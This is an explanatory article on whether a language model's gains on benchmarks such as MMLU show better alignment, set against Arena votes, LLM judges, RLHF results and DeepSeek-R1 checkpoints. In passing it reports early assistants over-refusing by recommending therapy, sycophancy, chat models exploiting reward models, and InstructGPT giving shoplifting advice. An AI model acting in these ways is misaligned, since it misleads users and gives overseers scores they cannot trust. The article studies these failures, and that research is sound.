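# Benchmark Scores and Human Preferences: Whether Gains on Standard Tests Show That a Language Model Is Better Aligned

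## Benchmark scores, human preference and how each is measured

Developers and researchers rank language models in two main ways. A standard benchmark is a fixed set of questions with checkable answers, which a program marks automatically. A preference measure is any score built from judgements of which answer is better, made by people or by another model in their place. A gain in a model's benchmark scores suggests that it is more capable. The model may also be better aligned, in the loose sense that it does more of what people want and causes less harm. Whether the gain shows this depends on what each measure records and on how developers turn a raw language model into a chatbot, because different stages of that work affect different measures.

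### From base model to chat model

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, and training raises the probability of the token that actually followed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 6 trillion tokens in a first pass and 100 billion in a second. Most of a model's knowledge of subjects such as chemistry or law comes from this stage, but a base model does not make a good assistant. It may answer a question, or it may continue with more questions, because web pages contain many lists of questions.

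A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a base model further trained to answer users in conversation. An early template was InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). InstructGPT has the same architecture as GPT-3 and differs only in its extra training on data from people. Pairs like this are useful for research because, if the two models score differently on a test, the extra training is the obvious cause.

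That extra training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts, pair each with a good response, and continue training the model on those pairs with next-token prediction. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) says this teaches the model to follow instructions and format its responses well. The conversational version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.2 million such examples, some drawn from other companies' models. Because the model learns by imitating good answers, it gets no information about which of two passable answers is better.

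Preference tuning trains a language model on information about which answers people prefer. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the chat model so that its answers score higher. A later method, direct preference optimization, trains the chat model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a reward model.

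Many developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a fixed rule checks whether the answer is right and preferences play no part. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. The last stage rewards correct answers to checkable questions, similar to those in benchmarks. This makes a modern chat model's scores harder to interpret, because one stage can raise its benchmark scores and another its preference ratings without either gain causing the other.

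### How a benchmark is scored

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the benchmark that comes up most often in this field. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine, US history and elementary mathematics. Students gathered the questions from practice exams and other free sources online.

One of the high-school mathematics questions gives the list 25, 26, ..., 100 and asks how many numbers are in it. The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The answer is B because both ends count; anyone who only subtracts 25 from 100 will choose A. The tester writes a prompt that begins with a line introducing multiple-choice questions on the subject, followed by up to five solved examples, each ending with the correct letter, then the question itself and the word "Answer:". The solved examples,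 called few-shot examples, show the format to a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. The tester then checks which of the four letters the model gives the highest probability as the next token. If the probabilities are 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.1 for D, the model gets the mark. If A were at 0.45 and B at 0.40, it would get nothing. Accuracy is the share of questions marked right, and guessing yields 25 per cent.

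The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9 per cent on MMLU in 2020. Hendrycks and colleagues measured 34.5 per cent for crowd workers without special training and estimated 89.8 per cent for experts. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent, which left little room for improvement.

Under this procedure the model never writes a sentence, so the score doesn't reflect whether it would have explained the answer clearly, padded it, refused to give it or insulted the person asking. Other benchmarks have the model produce, for example, a final number or code that must pass prepared tests, but they also score only what a program can check. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists further weaknesses of fixed tests: the questions are not open-ended, the answers can leak into training data over time, and many complex tasks have no agreed right answer.

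### How votes become ratings

Chiang and colleagues wrote that paper to describe an alternative, the public site now called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how voting works. A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing the better model, calling a tie or marking both answers as bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. The site had gathered about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, and more than 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper better known for criticizing how companies could manipulate the rankings.

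To get from votes to a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number and predicts each contest from the difference between two of them. On the scale familiar from chess, where the numbers are called Elo ratings, a model rated *a* meets a model rated *b* and

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. A should therefore win 1/1.56, or about 64 per cent, of the time. A gap of 200 points gives 76 per cent, and a gap of 400 gives odds of ten to one. In December 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the group that then ran the site, listed GPT-4-Turbo at 1217 and a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo at 1112. By the formula, GPT-4-Turbo should have won about 65 per cent of their meetings, with voters preferring the weaker model about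 a third of the time.

A program estimates the ratings by finding the set that makes the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. Because predicted win rates depend only on the differences between ratings, the method can compare two models that were never paired in a vote. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, then A should beat C 76 per cent of the time. Arena at first used the chess rating system itself, which updates ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. That suits players who improve with practice, but LMSYS dropped it because a released model mostly stays the same and the order of the votes should not matter.

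The ratings have no fixed zero point. Adding 500 to every model's rating would change none of the predictions, so a rating shows how a model compares with the others in the pool, not whether its answers are good. Votes that both answers are bad give some information about quality, but analysts do not always keep them. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), for instance, leaves them out when it fits ratings to Arena data. A single rating also does not show what voters were responding to. LMArena, the company that now runs the site, publishes a second set of rankings that uses an extended Bradley-Terry model to adjust for the style of the answers.

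### Models as judges

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often use a strong language model as the judge, as in three common tests, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The judge, originally GPT-4, either scores each answer out of ten or picks the better of two. AlpacaEval (805 prompts) and Arena-Hard (500 prompts, more technical) compare each model's answers with those of a fixed version of GPT-4 and report how often the judge prefers the tested model's.

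Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench with those of 58 human experts, most of them graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85 per cent of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81 per cent of the time. Including ties lowered these figures to 66 and 63 per cent. Agreement rose as the gap in quality between the two models widened, from about 70 per cent for closely matched models to nearly 100 per cent for very unequal ones.

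They also documented biases in the judges. To test for position bias, a preference for answers in a particular position, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed the judge both answers in each order. To test for verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers, they took 23 answers containing a numbered list and put a reworded copy of the list before the original, doubling the list's length without adding information.

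| Judge (2023) | Same verdict after the swap | Preferred the padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 8.7% |

The swap test was hard because the two answers were nearly alike. Zheng and colleagues also suspected that judges favour their own writing, but they could not tell from their data whether this was true.

Those judges are long obsolete. In the largest recent check, *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges, including several models released in early 2026, through about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with human experts on 79 to 85 per cent of non-tied votes, so even the best did not exceed GPT-4's figure from three years earlier. On JudgeBench, where the labels mark objective correctness, the same judges scored from under 65 per cent to over 96. Models have become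 much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they seem to have hit a ceiling on matters of taste, probably because the people they are compared with disagree among themselves.

Norman and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement two judges would reach by chance. They report that 85 per cent agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48, but if chance agreement is one in three, the kappa should be about 0.77. The 85 per cent figure probably excludes ties, while the kappa includes them. With ties included, GPT-4's agreement in 2023 was 66 per cent, which gives a kappa of 0.49 by the same formula.

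The biases have shrunk unevenly. In the same study, position bias (how far the first-placed answer's share of wins is from one half) ran from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Verbosity bias was close to zero for every judge, though only under one set of judging instructions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with expanded versions and found that Llama and two other judges still clearly favoured the longer text, while Claude slightly favoured the shorter one. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) had GPT-4o give verdicts without reasoning. Swapping the order of the answers produced inconsistent verdicts in 58.3 per cent of cases on AlpacaEval and 50.7 per cent on Arena-Hard, though some of those pairs were too close to call. The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and treat a contradiction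 as a tie.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that, on prompts with no objectively correct answer, three LLM judges agreed with people about 70 per cent of the time and with one another about 80 per cent. The judges share some preferences that people do not, so a second judge's agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. These problems are tolerable when ranking models that differ a good deal. But a model's answers before and after light tuning are alike, so the judge's biases can be as large as the effect of the tuning.

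Reward models, which are used in training, can also measure preference because they assign a score to any answer. Most learn by the same Bradley-Terry formula that Arena uses, applied to answers instead of models. Training raises the score of the answer that people chose relative to the one they rejected. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the formula suits reward models less naturally than it suits Arena, where each model had about 8,000 votes on average by early 2024. A reward model must score answers that nobody has compared. It scores each answer separately, so it has no position bias, but *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found reward models somewhat worse than other judges at predicting which code developers prefer. After a chat model has been trained to score highly on a reward model, a higher score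 on that same reward model is poor evidence that people would like the answers more, because the chat model may have learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

### Three meanings of alignment

Papers use "alignment" to mean at least three things, and a result about one can easily be mistaken for a result about another. The first is winning votes, which is roughly how Liu and colleagues use the word. In a footnote, they define alignment as following instructions and giving helpful, high-quality responses, and they distinguish it from safety. They treat Arena's rankings as the gold standard.

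The second is being helpful and harmless, which means doing what the user needs without causing or assisting harm. The InstructGPT paper describes a goal close to helpfulness, which is training models to act in accordance with the user's intention. Votes measure harmlessness badly, because a person who wants instructions for something dangerous may well vote for the model that supplies them. Zheng and colleagues concede that their work stresses helpfulness and largely neglects safety.

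The third meaning is serving what people would want on reflection, once they knew the facts and had seen the consequences. People vote within minutes of getting an answer, too soon to see those consequences. Someone who asks about a business plan may prefer the reply that praises it, then regret that preference a year later when the money is gone. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. It can make a model better aligned in the first sense while making it worse aligned in the third.

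### Two kinds of comparison

Studies that compare benchmark scores with human preferences usually report a correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Spearman's correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, so it depends only on how closely the two rankings of the models agree.

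Liu and colleagues, for example, combined their own test of judging ability with a rule-checked test of instruction-following and got a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with Arena's rankings across 23 models. That is a close match, but the models differ in size, training data and tuning, and developers with more money and skill tend to improve everything together. The correlation therefore doesn't show what would happen to any one model's Arena ranking if its developer trained it to score higher on the test.

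A comparison across models can show whether those that score higher on benchmarks also please people more, which is useful to someone choosing among finished products. To find out whether tuning a given model changes both measures, researchers have to compare that model before and after a stage of training. This second comparison bears more directly on whether a benchmark gain is evidence of better alignment. The results can differ, as Zheng and colleagues noticed in 2023: people strongly prefer chat models to the base models underneath them, even where the two have nearly the same MMLU scores.

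## Chat models compared with their base models, 2022–2023

Zheng and colleagues wrote in the introduction to their paper that MMLU and HELM, a large collection of automatic tests, "cannot effectively tell the difference" between a chat model and its base, and gave this as a reason for building new tests. Their example was an MMLU question about what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds. LLaMA-13B, a base model with 13 billion parameters, and Vicuna-13B, a chat model the team had made from it, both answered that the money supply increases. When the user then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, Vicuna wrote about interest rates, inflation and employment, while LLaMA produced a numbered list in which every item repeated the phrase "increasing the money supply".

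### The LLaMA and Vicuna scores

The same paper has scores for ten models. Eight are either Meta's LLaMA base models or chat models built on LLaMA.

| Model | Tuning data (tokens) | MMLU (five solved examples) | TruthfulQA (no examples) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2 | 0.22 | 2.74 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 47.0 | 0.26 | 2.61 |
| Alpaca-7B | 4.4 million | 40.1 | 0.26 | 4.54 |
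| Alpaca-13B | 4.4 million | 48.1 | 0.30 | 4.53 |
| Vicuna-7B (selected) | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 0.32 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B (single) | 184 million | 44.1 | 0.30 | 6.04 |
| Vicuna-7B (all) | 370 million | 47.1 | 0.32 | 6.00 |
| Vicuna-13B (all) | 370 million | 52.1 | 0.35 | 6.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | not given | 70.0 | not given | 7.94 |
| GPT-4 | not given | 86.4 | not given | 8.99 |

Alpaca was trained on 52,000 single instructions with short answers. Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted on the site ShareGPT, about 125,000 after cleaning. The "single" version was trained on only the first exchange of each conversation. For the "selected" version, the team took conversations with at least three turns written by GPT-4, used an algorithm to sort them into 3,000 clusters, and kept the most central one from each. The MT-Bench figure is the average of GPT-4's grades for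 all 160 turns.

The best support for the claim is a pair of models with nearly the same MMLU score. LLaMA-13B scores 47.0 and Vicuna-7B, tuned on all the conversations, scores 47.1, but their MT-Bench scores are 2.61 and 6.00. The pair shows that MMLU can miss a large difference in how well a model converses. It can't show what tuning did to either model, because they are different models and one is nearly twice the size of the other.

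The MMLU scores of Vicuna and its base model, LLaMA, count against Zheng and colleagues' claim that the benchmark cannot distinguish chat models from their base models. Full tuning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 35.2 to 47.1, a gain of 12 points. Because guessing earns 25 per cent, the model's margin over chance more than doubled, from 10 points to 22. MMLU is long enough that luck would move the score by less than one point. The 13-billion-parameter model gained 5 points. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper that tuning on conversations consistently improved MMLU scores and that more data improved them more.

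Training on only the 3,000 selected conversations raised Vicuna-7B's MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95 and its MMLU score by 2 points. Using the full set instead added another 10 points on MMLU but only 0.05 on MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a small set of good conversations quickly teaches a style that GPT-4 likes without adding much to MMLU. The sets differ in more than size, since the selected one has only long GPT-4 conversations and the team trained on it for five passes, compared with three for the full set.

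Alpaca-7B was tuned on almost the same amount of data as the selected Vicuna, but scored 3 points higher on MMLU and 1.4 points lower on MT-Bench. Alpaca's training answers averaged 65 tokens, compared with 343 for the selected Vicuna's, and this difference in length may explain part of the MT-Bench gap.

Across all ten models in the table, Pearson's correlation between MMLU and MT-Bench scores is 0.78. Without GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it falls to 0.33, which is hard to distinguish from zero with only eight models. Those two models score highest on both benchmarks and account for most of the correlation.

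GPT-4 graded the MT-Bench answers, and Vicuna had been trained to imitate ChatGPT, so a bias toward writing like GPT-4's own could have raised Vicuna's score. That bias is unlikely to explain a gap of three points, though, because when human experts compared six of the models, including LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, the win rates closely matched those from the LLM judges. The larger problem is that Vicuna had only supervised fine-tuning and no preference tuning, so the table is evidence about imitating a chatbot and does not show how RLHF affects benchmark scores. The table also has no HELM scores, so the part of the claim about HELM is asserted without evidence.

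### GPT-4's exams before and after tuning

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) comes closer to testing preference tuning, because it compares one model before and after RLHF. OpenAI gave both versions the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, including the LSAT (the American law school admission test) and sommelier qualifications. The base model averaged 73.7 per cent and the tuned model 74.0. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability comes mainly from pretraining and that RLHF does not significantly affect it.

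Scores on individual exams changed more than the average did. The tuned model did better on 13 exams and worse on 15, and the typical change was between 5 and 6 points.

| Exam (multiple-choice part) | Base GPT-4 | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AMC 12 (mathematics) | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| SAT Math | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% |
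| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% |

These changes are partly noise. The two AP Microeconomics scores correspond to 54 and 46 right answers out of 60. OpenAI had the model write an explanation before each answer, with some randomness in the wording, so a second run would have given somewhat different scores. But both chemistry exams rose by more than 11 points and both economics exams fell, which suggests that a few of the changes were real. Based on the spread of the 28 changes, the average change has a standard error of about 1.3 points. This rules out a large overall effect of tuning, but a gain or loss of two points could easily go undetected.

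The exams can't show that scores diverge from human preferences, because neither the report's main text nor its technical appendices include a preference test between the base and tuned versions of GPT-4. The report's preference test instead compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, a different and weaker model. It used 5,214 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT or to OpenAI's programming interface, and people preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2 per cent of them. People would almost certainly prefer the tuned GPT-4 to its base as well, but that is an inference from other models.

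OpenAI did find that tuning made the model less well calibrated, which exam accuracy does not measure. On a subset of MMLU, when the base model gave an answer a 70 per cent probability, it was right about 70 per cent of the time. After tuning, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy much less well. This change matters to anyone who needs to know when to trust an answer, but a voter comparing two replies is unlikely to notice it.

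### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

The year before, OpenAI had published both preference and benchmark results for its InstructGPT models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how about 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts and ranked sets of four to nine answers from the models. OpenAI used their work to tune GPT-3 in three sizes. The reinforcement learning for the largest took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3.

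Preference tuning raised people's ratings of the answers more than a hundredfold increase in model size did. The contractors preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the full GPT-3, with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors chose InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

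OpenAI reported that the same training lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including SQuAD (questions about a passage), DROP (questions about a passage that also need arithmetic), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene), and a test of French-to-English translation. The researchers called this loss of capability in exchange for a better-behaved model an "alignment tax". They worried that a high tax would tempt developers to use unaligned models instead. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, still uses the term for the drop in other scores that preference training can cause.

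OpenAI's remedy was to keep some of the original training going during reinforcement learning. In simplified notation, the training maximizes

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ × average of log π(z).

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model after supervised fine-tuning, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The β term is a penalty that grows as the model's answers move away from those π₀ would give. The last term rewards the model for accurately predicting z, which is ordinary text from the pretraining data. Setting γ to zero gives the plain version of RLHF that produced the tax.

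Mixing in the pretraining text reduced the declines in score on every dataset. The HellaSwag score rose above GPT-3's, but the scores on DROP, SQuAD and translation stayed below GPT-3's. The researchers also tried a larger β, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, but this reduced reward considerably and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores. The contractors liked the models about equally with and without the pretraining text, so a developer could improve the benchmark scores without visibly affecting preference.

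OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two large collections of standard language tasks with instructions attached, using about a million examples from each. Training of this kind should help most on benchmarks. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 model 79 per cent, and they rated both models about as highly as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt. The researchers mainly attribute this to what customers used the models for. Classification and question answering, the main tasks in such collections, made up only about 18 per cent of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent.

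People preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 mostly because it was more helpful. InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. It was no less toxic without that request, and much more toxic when the prompt asked for toxic text. One test prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store. GPT-3 continued with a list of other questions, such as how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT gave practical advice on shoplifting. OpenAI had told its contractors to put helpfulness first when they compared answers for training, and the model learned to follow instructions.

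### Anthropic's larger models lost nothing

One month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the alignment tax could disappear. They applied RLHF to models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters and tested them on several benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and TriviaQA. The small models scored much lower than their base models. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters beat their base models when the prompt contained no solved examples and matched them when it did. The team called this gain an "alignment bonus" and warned that research on small models alone could mislead people about large ones. RLHF on ordinary conversation also improved the programming scores of models that had first been fine-tuned on code.

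Size alone is unlikely to explain the difference from OpenAI's result, since the full GPT-3 was more than three times as large as Anthropic's biggest model. The two groups also used different tests. Anthropic's were mainly multiple-choice questions and short completions, while OpenAI's losses were mostly in reading comprehension and translation. Both groups tested on HellaSwag, where their results conflict, since plain RLHF lowered the score at OpenAI and raised it for Anthropic's larger models. Anthropic skipped the supervised fine-tuning that OpenAI did first. Its human feedback also came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, which Bai and colleagues mention as a possible reason why the large models fared better. Nobody varied these factors one at a time, so the cause remains uncertain, but Anthropic's results show that preference tuning does not inevitably lower benchmark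 scores.

Crowdworkers also clearly preferred the tuned models, so for Anthropic's large models, preference rose while benchmark scores rose or held steady. Nothing in the study suggests that one gain caused the other. The preference data had known flaws. Anthropic had told its workers that lying isn't helpful, but they often chose answers with broken web links. They also agreed with the company's researchers only about 63 per cent of the time.

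Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and the two conflicted. A reward model trained on only one kind of judgement did much worse than chance at predicting the other. A chat model tuned only for helpfulness was far easier to provoke into harmful answers than one tuned for both. Some early versions were too cautious and recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, because refusing or deflecting easily earned a good harmlessness score. Harmlessness therefore has to be measured separately, even when benchmark scores and helpfulness ratings rise together.

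### How solved examples hide the effect of tuning

Anthropic's results showed gains when the prompt had no examples and none when it did. A plausible explanation is that a base model given a bare question has to infer what kind of document it is continuing before it can use what it learned in training. In one test for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI gave GPT-3 a short program and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, labelled A to D, and stopped. It did answer the question on about half of the attempts, so it could often interpret the code but did not reliably treat the prompt as a request for an answer.

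Tuning teaches a model to respond to a question by answering it, and solved examples in the prompt have the same effect. After five multiple-choice questions, each followed by the letter of its answer, the most probable continuation of the sixth is also a letter, and a base model with the relevant knowledge will tend to pick the right one. Because the examples already supply this part of what tuning teaches, the tuned model no longer has an advantage.

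OpenAI's multiple-choice exam prompts for GPT-4 began with the heading "ANSWER KEY" and a line announcing the answers to the exam, followed by several solved problems with written explanations and then the new problem. Documents like this are common on the web, and a base model can continue one without being trained as an assistant. OpenAI did not compare the base and tuned versions on essay questions. It said that its method of collecting written answers probably favours a model that can follow instructions, which makes it hard to compare the two "on an even footing". The result of 73.7 against 74.0 therefore comes only from multiple-choice questions, the format in which tuning had the least to add.

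Tuning can also lower a model's score without removing any of its knowledge. Bai and colleagues point out that RLHF concentrates a model's probability on a narrower range of outputs. If a test requires a rigid format that the tuned model would never use in conversation, the model may give every permitted answer a very low probability, and the score then depends on small differences among those probabilities. This may account for part of an alignment tax.

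This explanation does not fully account for LLaMA-7B's results. Its MMLU prompts already included five solved examples, and tuning on conversations still added 12 points. Zheng and colleagues do not explain the gain. A 7-billion-parameter model may need more than five examples to make full use of what it learned in pretraining. The ChatGPT conversations may also have taught it facts, given it practice with exam questions, or included some of the MMLU questions.

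TruthfulQA scores rose with tuning in all four studies. The benchmark asks questions that invite a popular misconception, such as whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. Among the 7-billion-parameter models in Zheng and colleagues' table, accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.32 after tuning on only 3,000 conversations. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although its smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Bai and colleagues found larger gains in larger models. The GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but it improved greatly after RLHF. Training a model to predict web text rewards it for repeating common errors, and tuning changes which claims from that text it will assert. A standard benchmark can detect preference tuning if it tests a behavior that the tuning changes, but most of MMLU tests knowledge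 that the model either has or lacks.

### Whether tuning teaches only style

*LIMA* (2023) extended the distinction between style and knowledge into a general hypothesis. Its researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning or preference data. On 300 test prompts, people compared its answers with those of five other chat models. LIMA beat DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with RLHF, and a version of Alpaca of the same size tuned on 52,000 examples. LIMA's answers were often as good as GPT-4's or better, and the researchers rated half of them excellent.

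They took this as strong support for what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, a small amount of tuning should be enough to make people prefer a model's answers, but even extensive tuning should not raise its score much on a test of knowledge. GPT-4's exam average and the Vicuna model tuned on 3,000 conversations fit this prediction. The Vicuna model tuned on the full set does not, unless LLaMA-7B had already learned the answers to another 12 per cent of the MMLU questions in pretraining but could not produce them.

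LIMA's experiment supports only half of the hypothesis. It showed that 1,000 examples can make a strong base model pleasant to use, but it measured only the quality of answers to ordinary prompts, so it did not show that more training, or another kind of training, adds nothing beyond style. In InstructGPT, contractors preferred the models trained with reinforcement learning to those that had only copied demonstrations. This is some evidence that preference tuning adds something that imitation doesn't, though what it added could still have been style.

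A year earlier, Bai and colleagues had also asked whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or only concentrates it on things it could already do. For much of the training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. They tentatively suggested using this relation to distinguish the two possibilities, guessing that while it holds, training might only be selecting among existing behaviours. They also conceded that the question itself might be ill-defined.

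Later work offers both support for the hypothesis and reasons to doubt it. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews several follow-up studies, including one that compared the most probable next tokens of base models with those of their chat versions, and concludes that much of the gap lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, which a short prompt or a careful choice of data can change. URIAL, a method that *OpenScholar* (2024) mentions in connection with LIMA, aims to align a base model without any tuning. But *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* also argues from its own experiments that the ability to reason may be less superficial than the earlier studies suggested. LIMA dates from before developers routinely used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and such training, as in DeepSeek-R1, is a harder test of the hypothesis than any available in 2023.

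### Whether the base models had a fair prompt

If solved examples can make up for missing tuning on a multiple-choice test, a good prompt might do the same in conversation. A comparison that gives a base model five examples on MMLU and none in a chat would exaggerate the difference between the two measures. Zheng and colleagues do not say how they prompted LLaMA on MT-Bench, so the prompt may account for an unknown part of the gap between 2.74 and 5.95.

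OpenAI tested how much of InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 could be closed with a better prompt. Two of its researchers competed, each spending an hour looking for text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions when placed before the user's request. They kept the text with the highest reward model scores. With it, GPT-3 lost to InstructGPT 71 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent without it. On the rating scale that Arena uses, this reduces InstructGPT's lead from about 300 points to about 155, so the prompt closed roughly half the gap, and a longer search might have closed more.

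Anthropic included the effect of a prompt in its baseline from the start. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) studied prompting as a simple way to turn a language model into an assistant. They found that the benefits of such modest measures grew with model size and that the measures did not make large models perform worse. Four months later, Bai and colleagues used as their baseline a model trained to behave as if sample conversations with a helpful assistant always came before the user's message. Crowdworkers still preferred the models tuned with RLHF.

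So the preference for chat models remains in a fairer test, though it is about half its original size in the one case where the figures allow an estimate. The unprompted comparison also has some value, because most people who type a question into a chatbot won't spend an hour looking for a prompt that makes it answer. For them, a model that needs such a prompt is less helpful than one that doesn't.

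## DeepSeek-R1: benchmark and preference scores at each stage of training

The comparisons from 2022 and 2023 mostly compared a finished chat model with its base, so they could rarely show which part of the tuning changed which score. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail. It describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and reports scores for five checkpoints, or saved versions, on both standard benchmarks and preference measures.

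| Checkpoint | MMLU | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 88.8 | 77.9 | 1444 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | 89.1 | 59.0 | 1534 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | 91.2 | 74.0 | 1687 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 1746 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | 90.8 | 79.8 | 2029 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition in which every answer is a number. Codeforces is a site for programming contests that gives contestants ratings like those in chess. IF-Eval uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions about their form. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are the two preference measures, and GPT-4-Turbo was the judge for both.

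R1-Zero, Dev1 and Dev3 each started from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Dev2 and R1 each continued training from the checkpoint in the row above. The five rows therefore contain only two before-and-after comparisons, Dev1 with Dev2 and Dev3 with R1.

### R1-Zero: a reward for correct answers

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to the base model without first training it on example answers. The questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic. A program rewarded correct answers, checking each one against the known result or running the code on test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers that kept the reasoning and the result in separately labelled parts. The team did not use reward models for these questions because it had seen models learn to exploit reward models during long training.

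The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question 16 times. It then compares each answer's reward, r, with those of the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, the other 12 score 0, and all 16 have the right format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

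Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. It learned to write longer chains of reasoning in which it checked its work and tried other approaches.

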